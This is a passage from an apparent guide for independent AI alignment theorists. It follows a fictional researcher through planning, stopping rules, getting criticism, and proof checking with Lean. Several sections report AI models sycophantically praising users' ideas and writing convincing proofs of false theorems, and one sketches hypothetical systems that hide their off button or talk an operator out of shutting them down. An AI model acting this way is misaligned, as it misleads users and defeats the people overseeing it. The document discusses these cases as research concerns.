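Ruth then discovers that Cifuentes had already proved her theorem in February, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). It is the extension he was due to present at Dovetail, and it holds as long as the agent achieves more than half the best possible success rate.

The proof works because the goals don't reward speed. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door, however badly it sees. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it chooses between "at most" and "more than". Cifuentes admits that the result is somewhat counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. He explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without realizing it. He leaves open what anyone could recover if the goals mentioned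 only things the agent can observe, and calls this "a concrete project". He also suspects that the theorem might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly.

Ruth's first thought is to take up the concrete project. But everyone who read the paper has seen the same suggestion, and by March, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) had answered part of its question. Nayebi's agents bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. He proved that an agent that bets well on average must remember enough to tell apart any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. A simple bet doesn't reveal the exact probability, because an agent will bet the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. To estimate the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between the event and a series of lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced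 odds and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most five percentage points. This method recovers the probabilities of observations, but different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so part of the question is still open.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, June 2026) studies agents that can see their current state but don't know which of several environments they are in. It proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish them. *World Models in Pieces* came out the same month, bringing the total to at least four follow-ups in five months. If Ruth stayed with her original question or the obvious next one, she would be competing alone against several researchers who had a head start.

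Ruth turns to speed instead. Nayebi's agents follow a fixed series of actions after placing their bets, so it doesn't matter how quickly they could have moved. Yamin and colleagues do discount later rewards, but their agents can see which state they are in. She also knows from the coastguard how long a searcher with poor sight takes to reach a target, which few alignment theorists are likely to have studied.

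A short calculation convinces her that the problem is real. Suppose the door opens on 75% of tries, and the robot must choose between having it open on both of two tries and having it open at most once. The chances are 56% and 44%, so the robot chooses "both". Now suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a goal by 0.95, and whenever the door opens, the robot goes through and needs ten extra steps to get back for its next try. "Both" is now worth 0.5625 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.34. "At most once" is worth 0.25 + 0.1875 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.36, because in most of its successes the door stays shut on the first try and the robot loses no time. The robot now chooses "at most once", although the door still opens on 75% of tries. An overseer who interpreted this choice in the old way would conclude that the door opens less than 71% of the time.

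This shows that one way of interpreting an agent's choices can fail, but other goals might still reveal the right probability. Ruth therefore asks whether two different environments can lead a hurried agent with poor sight to make the same choices on every goal. She plans to start with environments that have only three states, which all look alike. That seems feasible in six months, while a general answer may not be. Her theory of change is now more modest. If she finds such a pair, people who hope to rely on extracted world models will know of a case in which they can't. A tiny example would be enough, so it doesn't matter that nobody can list every state of the real world.

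Benson-Tilsen might still think Ruth has chosen badly. In his example, someone studies a chess-playing AI and realizes it is too simple to teach them much about minds. They should then suspect the same of anything else that isn't like a mind. A robot with a sticking door is simpler still. Ruth could reply that she is testing a method others may use on more complicated systems, but this is a good reply only if they intend to use it.

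She also writes down what would show that her question is bad. Nayebi's lotteries might already solve the problem. If the robot chooses between one try at the door and a lottery drawn at the moment of that try, both options take equally long, so the delay no longer affects the choice. This may be impossible to arrange when nobody can see where the robot is. But if it works in every case that overseers care about, the effect of speed is a technicality and doesn't deserve six months of work. The question would also be bad if nobody who works on overseeing AI systems expects to extract world models this way. She can ask a few people in that field before she applies.

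## How to set milestones and decide when to stop

Ruth knows what would make her drop her question, but not when to check for it. In a department or company, somebody else would probably set the dates.

### Promising a product or exploring

Hobbhahn thinks independent researchers should intend from the start to publish a post that answers their research question. The answer can be negative, such as a list of things the author tried without success. He also suggests setting intermediate goals and deciding early how to judge whether the research succeeded. He was arguing against people who think planning is pointless because research is unpredictable and things can change rapidly.

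An early promise makes it harder to ignore that a project's scope is shrinking. In Hobbhahn's sketch of a typical grant, the researcher ends up answering a minor part of the original question. Someone who had promised to answer the whole question would at least have to admit that they hadn't.

The best argument for exploring comes from Wentworth's view that alignment lacks the right frames. If a researcher's main job is to find the right question, a plan that sets the question in advance commits them to the part most likely to be wrong. Byrnes's research gives this some support. In 2024 he followed many leads, most of them dead ends, but one grew into a series of eight posts. In January 2025 he read a book over the holidays that led him to spend a week on heritability, which he is unlikely to have planned. By December he thought that week had helped him a great deal. But he is judging his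 own detours, and it is easy to forget the ones that led nowhere.

A theorist who has to publish within six months will be tempted to choose a question they can already half answer, as Wentworth's Bob might. But one who only explores may end up like the former MIRI contractor, who let a deadline pass and lost two more months. One compromise is to promise to publish, by a set date, an account of how the question has changed and why. This leaves the researcher free to change the question, but they still need a way to tell whether they understand more than before.

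### Milestones for theory

A good milestone for theory is something that a critic could check and that the researcher could not produce without understanding the problem better. One example is a definition that gives the right answer in test cases written down beforehand. If the cases are picked afterwards, it is easy to pick ones that the definition passes. Suppose a theorist wants to define what makes a system safe to switch off. The definition should exclude a system that hides its off button, one that presses the button itself, and one that cuts the button's wire to save effort. The theorist first tries calling a system safe if its expected score doesn't depend on whether anyone presses the button. This excludes the first two systems but not the third, so the theorist knows what to fix.

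Another possible milestone is a proof for a special case, such as a system that makes only two decisions. The theorist should say in advance which difficulty of the full problem the special case keeps, because otherwise the proof may be easy for reasons that don't carry over. A counterexample is also worth aiming for. It may end a project in an afternoon, but it is a result and can save others from trying the same approach.

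Theorists can also keep a dated list of things that confuse them, crossing out an item only when they can write down an answer or explain why the question was badly put. The list may get longer as they learn, since answers raise new questions. The number of January's items crossed out by June is therefore a better measure of progress than the change in the list's length.

A single concrete example can be a milestone. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says that for years he had a vague idea of how human social instincts might work, but no example of an instinct that worked that way. In late 2023 he thought of one, a drive to feel liked or admired. After sorting out his confusion about social status, he had something definite to explain, and he spent most of 2024 working out how the brain might produce it.

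### Steven Byrnes's annual reviews

Byrnes has published reviews of his research for 2022, 2024 and 2025, each with a plan for the following year, so readers can compare his plans with what he did. He planned to begin 2025 by returning to the larger questions of what reward function a brain-like AGI should have (the rule that scores its behaviour as it learns), how to train and test it, and what its developers should do with it. He expected to go back to neuroscience later, and probably to turn some posts into a journal paper that spring.

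In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he reports that he did turn to alignment directly, publishing two posts on why he was less hopeful than many other researchers. He planned a third, about a world with several competing AGIs, but ended up with many notes and a lot of confusion. He dropped it for the time being, partly because he had come to expect that a single AI would dominate. He was proudest of his new terms and concepts for thinking about reward functions. He doesn't mention the journal paper, but he put a 200-page version of his introductory series on a preprint server.

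He also concluded that both of his general plans for aligning a brain-like AGI had severe problems, and that he had no better plan. Judged by what he published, 2025 was a good year, but he was still far from a solution. His running list of things he hadn't known in 2024 was useful because it recorded progress that neither his publications nor his distance from a solution showed.

For 2026, Byrnes still aimed to make progress towards solving the problem or proving that no solution exists. He next planned to work out what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do, and how its desires would change as it kept learning. In July he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), which describes four months of mostly focused work on applying his ideas about these instincts to AGI. He had already published two short pieces from this work, but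 the rest was too entangled to separate, so he put his notes into one very long post.

In the notes he corrects a mistake in his earlier thinking and describes how he had been going in circles. He would reject one approach because of one side of a dilemma, switch to another, and then reject that because of the other side, which made him feel that no good solution existed. He then realized that people would face the same dilemmas even if AGI were impossible, so he needed to be more open to accepting one side. For his next project, he chose to study why people's personalities differ, because it was useful and he could start on it.

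Byrnes's LessWrong profile lists 19 posts between late January and the end of August 2026, including one about ultraviolet light and cancer, so the number of posts would be a poor measure of progress on his main project. He published six of them after the July notes, and judging by their titles, none of those six was about personality.

Byrnes wrote all these reviews as an employee of Astera, where he is still a research fellow, so he could say publicly that he was stuck without endangering his next grant. According to The Org's *Steven Byrnes*, he had lived on grants for only about a year and a half before joining Astera. An independent researcher risks more by doing this, and a yearly review comes too late to help during a six-month grant. But anyone can compare their plan with the previous one every month and note what they dropped and why. Byrnes also relies on to-do lists, wall calendars,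 time-tracking software and an "accountability buddy", none of which requires an employer.

### Andy Matuschak's second year alone

Andy Matuschak works outside alignment, designing software meant to help people think and learn. He left Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, in early 2019. By the end of 2020, regular donations from supporters brought in about as much as a graduate student's fellowship. In *Reflections on 2020 as an independent researcher* (Matuschak, 2021), he says he had to search without guidance for structures that an institution would normally provide.

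He found that his sense of pace was wrong for research. In the technology industry, spending hundreds of hours on one problem is usually a bad idea, so after a few tens of hours he felt he had been stuck forever. But a hard research problem can take hundreds or thousands of hours. At 30 hours of concentrated work a week, 1,000 hours is nearly eight months, longer than many grants. A theorist who comes from industry may therefore give up too early.

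Matuschak also got distracted by building tools. In March 2020 he wrote a list of research questions, then began building software to help him study them. Nine months later he had made little progress on the questions because he had mostly been building. He had tried splitting his days, then his weeks, between building and thinking, without much success. A theorist can make the same mistake by perfecting notation or general machinery instead of working on the original question.

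Matuschak measures his progress partly by regularly estimating how much money he could usefully spend on his research in a year. His estimate rose from a few tens of thousands of dollars in early 2019 to one or two million by the end of 2020, because he had come to understand the work well enough to imagine what a team would do. A theorist could similarly ask how many separate problems they could now give to a capable assistant. Both measures are only the researcher's own estimates.

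His supporters expected regular updates, which tempted him to report successes. To resist this, he deliberately wrote about what was confusing, frustrating or not working. He thinks anyone who keeps advertising their great progress will lose sight of what is actually happening.

### The retracted experiment on deadlines

The journal *Psychological Science* retracted *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, on 2 September 2026, so it is no longer safe to rely on. It had been the best-known evidence on deadlines for more than twenty years. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people who set their own deadlines did better than people with only a final date, and that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else worked best.

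In an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts, each containing 100 errors. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. Twenty people had to submit one text a week, twenty set their own deadlines, and twenty had only the final deadline. People with weekly deadlines corrected an average of 136.1 errors, compared with 71.1 for those with only the final deadline.

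Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the experiment with 124 people and twice the pay. They found no measurable effect of deadlines on errors found, lateness or earnings. Many people never finished, and even the group with weekly deadlines submitted only 52% of its texts. With about 41 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

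Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, then examined a copy of the original data. Of the 20 people with only a final date, 18 had a "twin" who had made the same number of corrections as they had in each of the three texts. Simonsohn and his colleagues concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up. The original paper's other experiment compared two classes on an executive course. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they write that someone had altered 13 of the 49 final grades in the class that set its own deadlines, and that 12 of the changes favoured the original paper's hypothesis.

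Wertenbroch, who as far as is known never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), Ariely said the data could not be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened.

Other experiments give no more support to intermediate deadlines. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (2010), Burger, Charness and Lynham let participants earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. They found that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination nor helped people finish. Hyndman and Bisin report that over 60% of participants succeeded without weekly targets, compared with about 40% with them. In an earlier experiment by Hyndman and Bisin, deadlines that allowed no late work also made people do worse. They thought participants had put off the tasks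 and then found them harder than expected.

None of these experiments tested researchers, and people know how to proofread, whereas theorists often don't know how to solve their problem. Still, the results give theorists little reason to expect that deadlines alone will make them produce more. In Hyndman and Bisin's study, about nine in ten of the people who could set binding deadlines did so, even though the deadlines brought no measurable benefit, so wanting a deadline is poor evidence that it will help. Theorists may find dates more useful for deciding whether to continue a project.

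### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for dropping or changing a project. Hobbhahn says people often stop too late because they can't tell whether they have tried hard enough. He borrows a question from grantmaking and asks how likely further exploration is to change the final decision.

A theorist who is about to stop might see a 10% chance that another month would reveal a good reason to continue. The extra month is then worthwhile on average only if that discovery would be worth at least ten months of work on the next-best project. By Hobbhahn's test, Matolcsi should have left ARC when the arguments there became repetitive, nine months before he did.

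The weakness of this test is that the researcher has a stake in the answer. The former MIRI contractor ignored a stopping date, which is harder to do if a friend knows the date and expects a written reason for continuing. The rule should also specify what result is due by that date, because otherwise almost any activity can seem like a reason to go on.

Money can also discourage people from stopping. Someone who stops four months into a six-month grant of $50,000 and returns the rest gives up about $16,700, or two months' income. Before accepting a grant, researchers could ask the funder whether they may change their research question and whether, if they stop early, they could keep one month's stipend while they look for other work. In this example, the funder would still get half the remaining money back.

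A first trial also has to be long enough to be fair. The reader who proposed eight weeks to Wentworth wanted less than a 10% chance that a funder would wrongly reject the resulting application. Wentworth guessed 12 to 16 weeks in a comment reply, which fits Dovetail's experience. If newcomers spend the first six weeks learning the background, as Dovetail's estimate suggests, an eight-week trial leaves two weeks for research, while 12 to 16 weeks leave six to ten. At $100,000 a year, the extra time costs $7,700 to $15,400. Wentworth also advised the reader to focus on writing up their process, which he thought would do more than their results to prevent a wrongful rejection.

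### A six-month plan for Ruth

Suppose Ruth gets her $50,000 and starts on Monday 3 May 2027. She wants to find out whether two different environments can lead a hurried robot with poor sight to make the same choices. She agrees on five dates with a former coastguard colleague, who has no say over her funding.

| Date | What is due | If she doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | A definition of "indistinguishable" that works in known cases | Two more weeks, then ask for help |
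| 9 July | Two clearly different doors that lead a hurried robot to the same choices | Drop the question if Nayebi's lotteries explain why |
| 27 August | A pair of environments that no bet can tell apart | Stop looking and keep what she has proved |
| 1 October | A draft for readers | Cut it down to the finished results |
| 29 October | Publication | Publish the draft with its gaps marked |

Under Ruth's first definition, two doors are indistinguishable if a hurried robot makes the same choice for both in every bet covering 100 tries. She tests the definition on a patient robot that can see everything, whose choices should reveal how often a door opens. But even this robot will make the same choices for doors that open on 70% and 70.01% of tries, because 100 tries are too few to separate them. With this definition, she would mistake a limit that applies to every robot for an effect of hurry.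 She changes the definition to require that the doors differ by at least ten percentage points and that the choices stay the same however many tries the bets cover. The new version works in her test cases, and she meets her first deadline.

In June Ruth finds her two doors. The first is the one from her first calculation. It opens on 75% of tries, and the robot has to walk ten steps back after each opening. This time, a bet pays only when the robot is back after its last try. Each opening therefore multiplies a bet's value by 0.75 for its probability and by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, for the delay. Each failure multiplies it by 0.25. If two bets cover the same number of tries, the robot's choice depends only on the ratio of these factors, 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.25, or about 1.8. The second door opens on about 64% of tries and needs no walk back, so its ratio is 0.64 / 0.36, which is also about 1.8. The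 robot therefore makes the same choices at both doors, however many tries the bets cover.

This isn't yet the result due in August, because other kinds of bet might distinguish the doors. One of them does, as Ruth had feared before applying. In it, the robot chooses between a prize if the door opens on the next try and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of the same prize, both paid at the moment of the try. The robot bets on the door that opens 75% of the time, but takes the ticket at the other one. Ruth then looks for environments in which the overseer can't tell when the robot makes its try, and so can't time the lottery draw. By 27 August she has neither found a pair that no bet can distinguish nor proved that none exists.

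Ruth has missed the milestone, but she has a new idea and wants another month. Her colleague asks how likely the month is to change her decision, and she guesses 10%. Even if she succeeded, the result would matter only to overseers who don't know when their system acts. Both specialists she consulted before applying record every action, so she stops looking.

She still has the two doors and a practical warning that overseers should make such bets pay out when the attempt is made. She spends September writing this up and plans to finish by 1 October. That would leave four weeks of funding, or about $7,700, so she asks her funder whether to return it or use it to choose her next question.

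## How to get criticism without colleagues

Ruth had two specialists to consult before she applied and a former colleague to hold her to her dates. In a department, or a group like Dovetail, she would have met such people every week. An independent theorist has to find them, and it helps to know which problems each kind of critic is likely to catch. An experienced researcher may recognize a plan that has failed before, but will seldom check a proof line by line. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formally written proof, but it doesn't check whether the plan has failed before.

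### Experienced researchers

Hobbhahn recommends writing a two- or three-page plan, partly as a way to ask for comments. The plan should give the project's goal, theory of change, concrete steps, and relation to other research on the topic. Hobbhahn suggests first sending a friendly message to people the researcher has met at conferences or who have written about similar topics, and sending the plan only if they agree to look at it. Those who are too busy may suggest another reader.

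People who send a plan too early get comments they could have made themselves, but if they wait too long, they may spend weeks on something that a senior person could have told them would probably fail. A good time for Ruth to send hers was after she had searched for prior work and before she applied for money. If she had sent it in her first week, a well-informed reader would probably just have told her about Cifuentes's theorem, which she found on her own.

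Hobbhahn also advises people to ask for little. A busy reader won't give detailed comments at this stage, but can say whether the project seems worthwhile and whether one person could do it. Theorists can make this easier by ending with a question that takes a few lines to answer. Ruth might ask someone who oversees AI systems whether they would know exactly when a system acts. The answer could help her decide to stop looking for environments that no bet can tell apart.

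Publishing a post and waiting for comments is less reliable than asking researchers directly. Wentworth says that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, because there are too many to read and explaining what is wrong with one takes a lot of work. They are much more likely to give their opinion if someone messages them to ask. Strangers who ask are still at a disadvantage. Altair, Dovetail's founder, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he has to vet applicants he doesn't know, which makes it much easier to deal with people he does. A theorist writing to a stranger could include a link to a short piece of finished work, so that the recipient can judge its quality.

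Some messages get no answer. One person who had developed a theory with help from an AI model wrote to several experts, never heard back, and guessed that they were swamped with nonsense that looked like the theory. Silence is therefore weak evidence that an idea is bad. So is a single dismissal, because experienced researchers in this field disagree so much. It helps to ask two people who disagree about alignment in general. If both object to the same step, that step probably needs attention.

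*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* illustrates how scarce reviewers' time is. It is an organizer's account of a program in which people would spend up to five weeks on the hard part of alignment. The organizer promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, and 298 people signed up, about half of them with doctorates. The organizer had planned to delegate the reviews, but a reviewer needed technical knowledge, an understanding of alignment research, the ability to explain things well and several free hours a day, and only the organizer had all of these.

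At 20 minutes each, 298 reviews would take about 99 hours, or two and a half full-time weeks. A teammate also built special software for the reviews, and repairing it took several more days. Research guides for the participants were much harder to write than expected. The programme started two weeks late, and only about 15 people took part. Next time the organizer will promise feedback to only the first 50 applicants. One reader thought the programme should have started on time and either dropped the feedback or sent it a month after the programme ended. People who apply to a programme mainly for the feedback should first find out who will write it.

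Other independent researchers usually have more time than senior ones. Hobbhahn counts even a quick monthly call with someone working on a related problem as a useful collaboration. He warns that newcomers will have to look for such people themselves, because most people don't announce what they are working on. Two theorists can also agree to read each other's drafts, so neither is asking for a favour. But they may share gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing that someone tried the idea ten years ago.

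### Forums

Wei Dai, who has worked independently for years, says his best ideas came from taking part in mailing lists and forums. In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, he recommends commenting on other people's posts, though he used to be embarrassed to tell people that this was mostly what he did. If you read a post intending to question it, you soon notice what background you lack, and wanting to avoid a stupid comment is a good reason to learn it. Some of his comments grew into posts of their own. He also credits forum discussions with updateless decision theory, his influential proposal for how an agent should choose, which combined partial ideas already in circulation.

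Commenting on other researchers' work can also make it easier to get criticism later. It teaches theorists what those researchers already believe, so they can explain their own ideas more efficiently. And theorists who have left several useful comments on someone's work are no longer complete strangers when they ask that person for an opinion.

One researcher agreed that this was a good strategy for alignment, which seemed to need ideas more than papers. But in many fields ideas are common, and the most useful contribution is to show that one works, which can take far longer than writing a comment. Long discussions may also end in agreement but leave a transcript that is little use to later readers. Dai accepted that his advice wouldn't suit everyone. A discussion might have led Ruth to her question about speed, but she would still have needed months alone to work on it.

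Forum readers also have favourite subjects, so the number of comments on a post depends a lot on its topic. A 50-year-old independent researcher warned Wentworth's readers that it was about equally valid to see LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as a big tent that welcomes every new idea, or as a place where researchers discuss the particular subproblems and styles of work they prefer. Good new ideas may get little response there, so the researcher advised people not to tie their self-worth to the response. Wentworth suggests opening with examples, because even readers with a technical background often skip dense mathematics.

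Readers have become warier since 2025, when forums began to receive many theories developed with a chatbot's encouragement. Raemon asked various chatbots where to post this sort of material, and all of them suggested LessWrong (*Raemon's Shortform*). According to *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, published on LessWrong in July 2025, experienced readers have seen dozens of worthless papers of this kind and stop reading when they recognize an AI model's writing style. Theorists who want comments should therefore write their own prose, even if it is a little clumsy.

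Even a lively forum discussion may leave out people who know something important. Transformer argues that the small community doing much of the work on AI safety doesn't scrutinize its ideas enough. Funders and researchers often live in the same few cities and share friends, so they can mistake agreement for truth. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, rediscover methods that already exist. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at mainstream machine learning conferences, and a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

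That answer should worry theorists in particular, since their questions often overlap with questions in older fields. Economists, for example, have long studied how to infer what people believe from the bets they accept. An economist might know a result that would save Ruth a month of work, but is unlikely to come across her post on LessWrong.

People who prefer forums reply that academic review is slow and often poor. Hobbhahn, speaking as head of Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in the rest of the world. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many now leave reviewing to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine learning conference, expanded its ethics rules to condemn this. Forums offer detailed, good-faith discussion within days.

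Hobbhahn's point about speed is strongest for experiments on the latest models. A definition of agency doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model, though other theorists can get to a result first, as Ruth has already seen. Conferences are slow, but a theorist can still get criticism from outside the forums by writing directly to an economist or a control engineer whose paper seems relevant and asking whether their field already has an answer.

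### Friends and other outsiders

Specialists fill in missing steps for each other. Two of them can discuss a scoring rule for an hour without asking how anyone would get a system to follow it, which is the kind of shell game Benson-Tilsen warns about. A friend who teaches history doesn't have this habit and may ask immediately. Matolcsi's friends found gaps in his team's plan in much the same way.

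Friends are less able to judge the answer. A good answer may take weeks of reading to appreciate, or the theorist may silence the friend with jargon. It helps to write the answer in one paragraph and ask the friend to explain it back. If the friend can't, the only problem may be the explanation, but the theorist now knows which step to recheck.

Friends can also be too kind. One newcomer to AI safety published essays for loyal readers who always encouraged her but never challenged a premise, so she couldn't tell whether she was making sense. When she posted the same ideas in AI forums and chat groups, strangers gave her specific and sometimes critical replies. She valued these more because the strangers had no reason to protect her feelings. Asking a friend to mark the first sentence they don't understand may work better than asking what they think, since they can answer without being rude.

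### AI models and proof assistants

Theorists no longer depend on a colleague to find mathematical errors. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do this checking, and AI models can now write proofs in the form it requires.

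In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked the proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release.

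Much smaller projects can use the same tools. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he was probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in autumn 2025, but about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that AI models had translated his papers into Lean correctly. In early 2026 he and a collaborator put two of their papers into Lean within a month, and more than a dozen others in their field have since done the same with their own work. Taylor also uses Lean on unfinished papers. Once he has checked one part of a long argument in Lean, he can take more risks with the rest.

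Checking math with Lean takes only some training and a subscription to a leading AI model, so it suits people who work alone. In *LEAN For Checking my Math*, chillphysicsenjoyer recommended Lean to a society of independent scientists because it is very easy to fool yourself in difficult mathematics, especially when an AI model is guiding you.

Someone still has to check that the proved statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A statement weaker than its author intended is more dangerous because it can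 have a valid proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with code, and in about 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard only that these papers came with checked code could easily believe that Lean had confirmed every main result.

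Lean can't check whether a definition captures the problem a researcher cares about. This mattered less for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it carefully. Volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Alignment theorists have no agreed definitions for shutdown, oversight or agency, so they usually have to write their own.

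A theorist might prove that under a certain scoring rule, a system will never press, hide or disconnect its off button. If the definitions cover the system, the button and the wire but not the operator, the proof can be flawless and a real system could still talk the operator out of pressing the button. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes the same danger in safety engineering, where designers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. If they draw it too small, their argument that the system is safe will omit some risks. Long thinks anyone who tries to apply these methods to a highly capable AI system will soon run into the unsolved questions of agent foundations.

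### Why a model's praise is weak evidence

AI models can also criticize ideas at any time and as often as a researcher likes, but they are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users more than the evidence supports. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* attributes this to the way companies train them. In mathematics and some other subjects, companies can reward a model for correct answers, but on vaguer questions they mostly reward it for answers that people like. Proving a lemma falls in the first group, while judging whether the lemma matters for alignment falls in the second.

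The same post describes users who believed that they and ChatGPT had discovered a new framework for AI alignment, often one involving evolution or recursion. It also warns that models become unreliable as soon as someone tries anything original. Events in 2026 have made that warning outdated for proofs. But no tool can check relevance the way a proof assistant checks a proof, so the warning about praise still applies. Telling a model to be "brutally honest" doesn't solve the problem either, because a critic who condemns everything is just as uninformative.

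*BrokenMath* (2025), by researchers at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and ETH Zurich, measured the problem in mathematics, where researchers can tell which answers are wrong. They altered problems from advanced competitions to make them false, and had 504 false theorems left after experts checked the results. When asked to prove these theorems, even leading models often produced convincing but incorrect proofs.

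To test whether the models had mistaken the false theorems for true ones, the researchers asked for proofs of the opposite statements, which were true. Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, attempted these in 97.7% of cases, and the rest were misunderstandings. So the same model would argue for either side on request, and a user who asks only for a proof may get one whether or not the statement is true.

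A later but weaker source, the automated research digest NBot (2026), reported in April that leading models accepted about 60% of the false mathematics in another test, BrokenArXiv. Suppose a theorist thinks a lemma is as likely to be true as false, and shows it to a model that accepts every true lemma and 60% of false ones. The model's approval raises the probability that the lemma is true from 50% to only 62.5%. Today's models may do better, but a theorist can't tell how much better from their praise alone.

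The LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025) for people whom a language model may have misled into believing they had made a breakthrough. The warning signs include a long conversation in which a model confirms the breakthrough, new terminology, no earlier publications in the field, and being told that one's doubts show the idea is valid. Some of these signs also fit honest newcomers to agent foundations, who often have no publications and need new terms, so they are a reason to test an idea rather than abandon it.

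The quickest of eggsyntax's tests is to show a summary of the idea to a leading model that the researcher hasn't used to discuss it, with memory and personalization switched off. The researcher should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They should ask, without revealing who wrote the summary, whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and how likely it is that the author has been fooled. If the answer is critical, they should not take it back to the original model, which may produce reasons to dismiss it.

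eggsyntax advises people who pass this test to make a prediction that could turn out to be false, record it publicly and run an experiment. They should do this before writing the shortest version they can and politely asking other people for comments. eggsyntax concedes that the experimental step doesn't quite suit pure mathematics and offers no replacement. For theorists, checking proofs in Lean can partly replace the experiment, and test cases written down in advance can show that a definition fails.

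One reader objected that much good science involves no experiments, and preferred to ask whether people know the state of the art in their field and have done the hard work of making an idea useful to other researchers. Those questions suit theory better, and a language model can help with the first. Another reader found that asking models for related work was one of the most productive ways to use them, because it also turns up people to contact.

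### Ruth looks for mistakes

By mid-September 2027 Ruth has a draft about her two doors. In it she claims that a hurried robot makes the same choices at both doors in every bet on how often the door opens, although one opens on 75% of tries and the other on about 64%. She has discussed the idea with the same AI model since June, so she asks a different one to judge it. She opens a new session with memory switched off, attaches the draft without her name, and asks the model to refute the main claim with a worked counterexample.

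The model finds one by comparing a bet that the door will open on a single try with a bet that it will open at least once in two tries. As before, each bet pays only when the robot is back after its last try. At the door with the long walk back, the single try is worth about 0.45 and the two tries about 0.43, so the robot chooses the single try. At the other door they are worth about 0.64 and 0.87, so it chooses the two tries. Ruth checks the arithmetic and finds the model is right. Her calculation in June had compared only bets with the same number of tries, a condition she had left out of the draft.

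After correcting the claim, she makes a second copy and plants a mistake in it, so that the 64% door opens on 68% of tries. She gives the two copies to separate fresh sessions and again asks the model for a refutation. It finds the planted mistake and finds nothing wrong with the real draft. If it had missed the planted mistake, its failure to find others would have been very weak evidence that the draft was correct. Catching one error doesn't prove that it would catch a subtler one, so she then does a formal check.

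Ruth asks a model to state and prove in Lean that there are two doors at which the robot always makes the same choices between bets covering the same number of tries. Lean accepts the proof within minutes. When she reads the statement, she sees that it doesn't require the doors to be different, and that the proof uses the same door twice. She adds the requirement from her May definition that the probabilities differ by at least ten percentage points. The new proof takes longer, but Lean accepts it too, and the statement now matches what she meant.

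Ruth now knows that her theorem is true, but not whether anyone needs it. In the last week of September she sends two pages to the specialists she consulted before applying, and asks whether the result would change how they test a system. One doesn't reply. The other skips the algebra and writes that her team usually rewards an agent only after a whole task is over, so a delay like this could mislead them. But the specialist can't picture anyone betting on doors, and asks for an example with a software agent. Ruth replaces the robot in her introduction with a programming agent that has to wait for a long series of tests after each successful change.

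## How to write up partial results

By October 2027 Ruth has proved a theorem about two doors but hasn't answered her original question. Many theorists will be in a similar position when their money runs out. They will have a partial result, meaning a special case, failed attempt, definition, conjecture or counterexample that falls short of the original aim. They may never finish the rest, so if they give in to the temptation to keep the partial result in a notebook until then, nobody else may ever see it.

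Unfinished work is worth publishing partly because other people can build on it. Cifuentes could extend the world-model theorem because Richens and colleagues had published it with its limitations instead of waiting until they could remove them.

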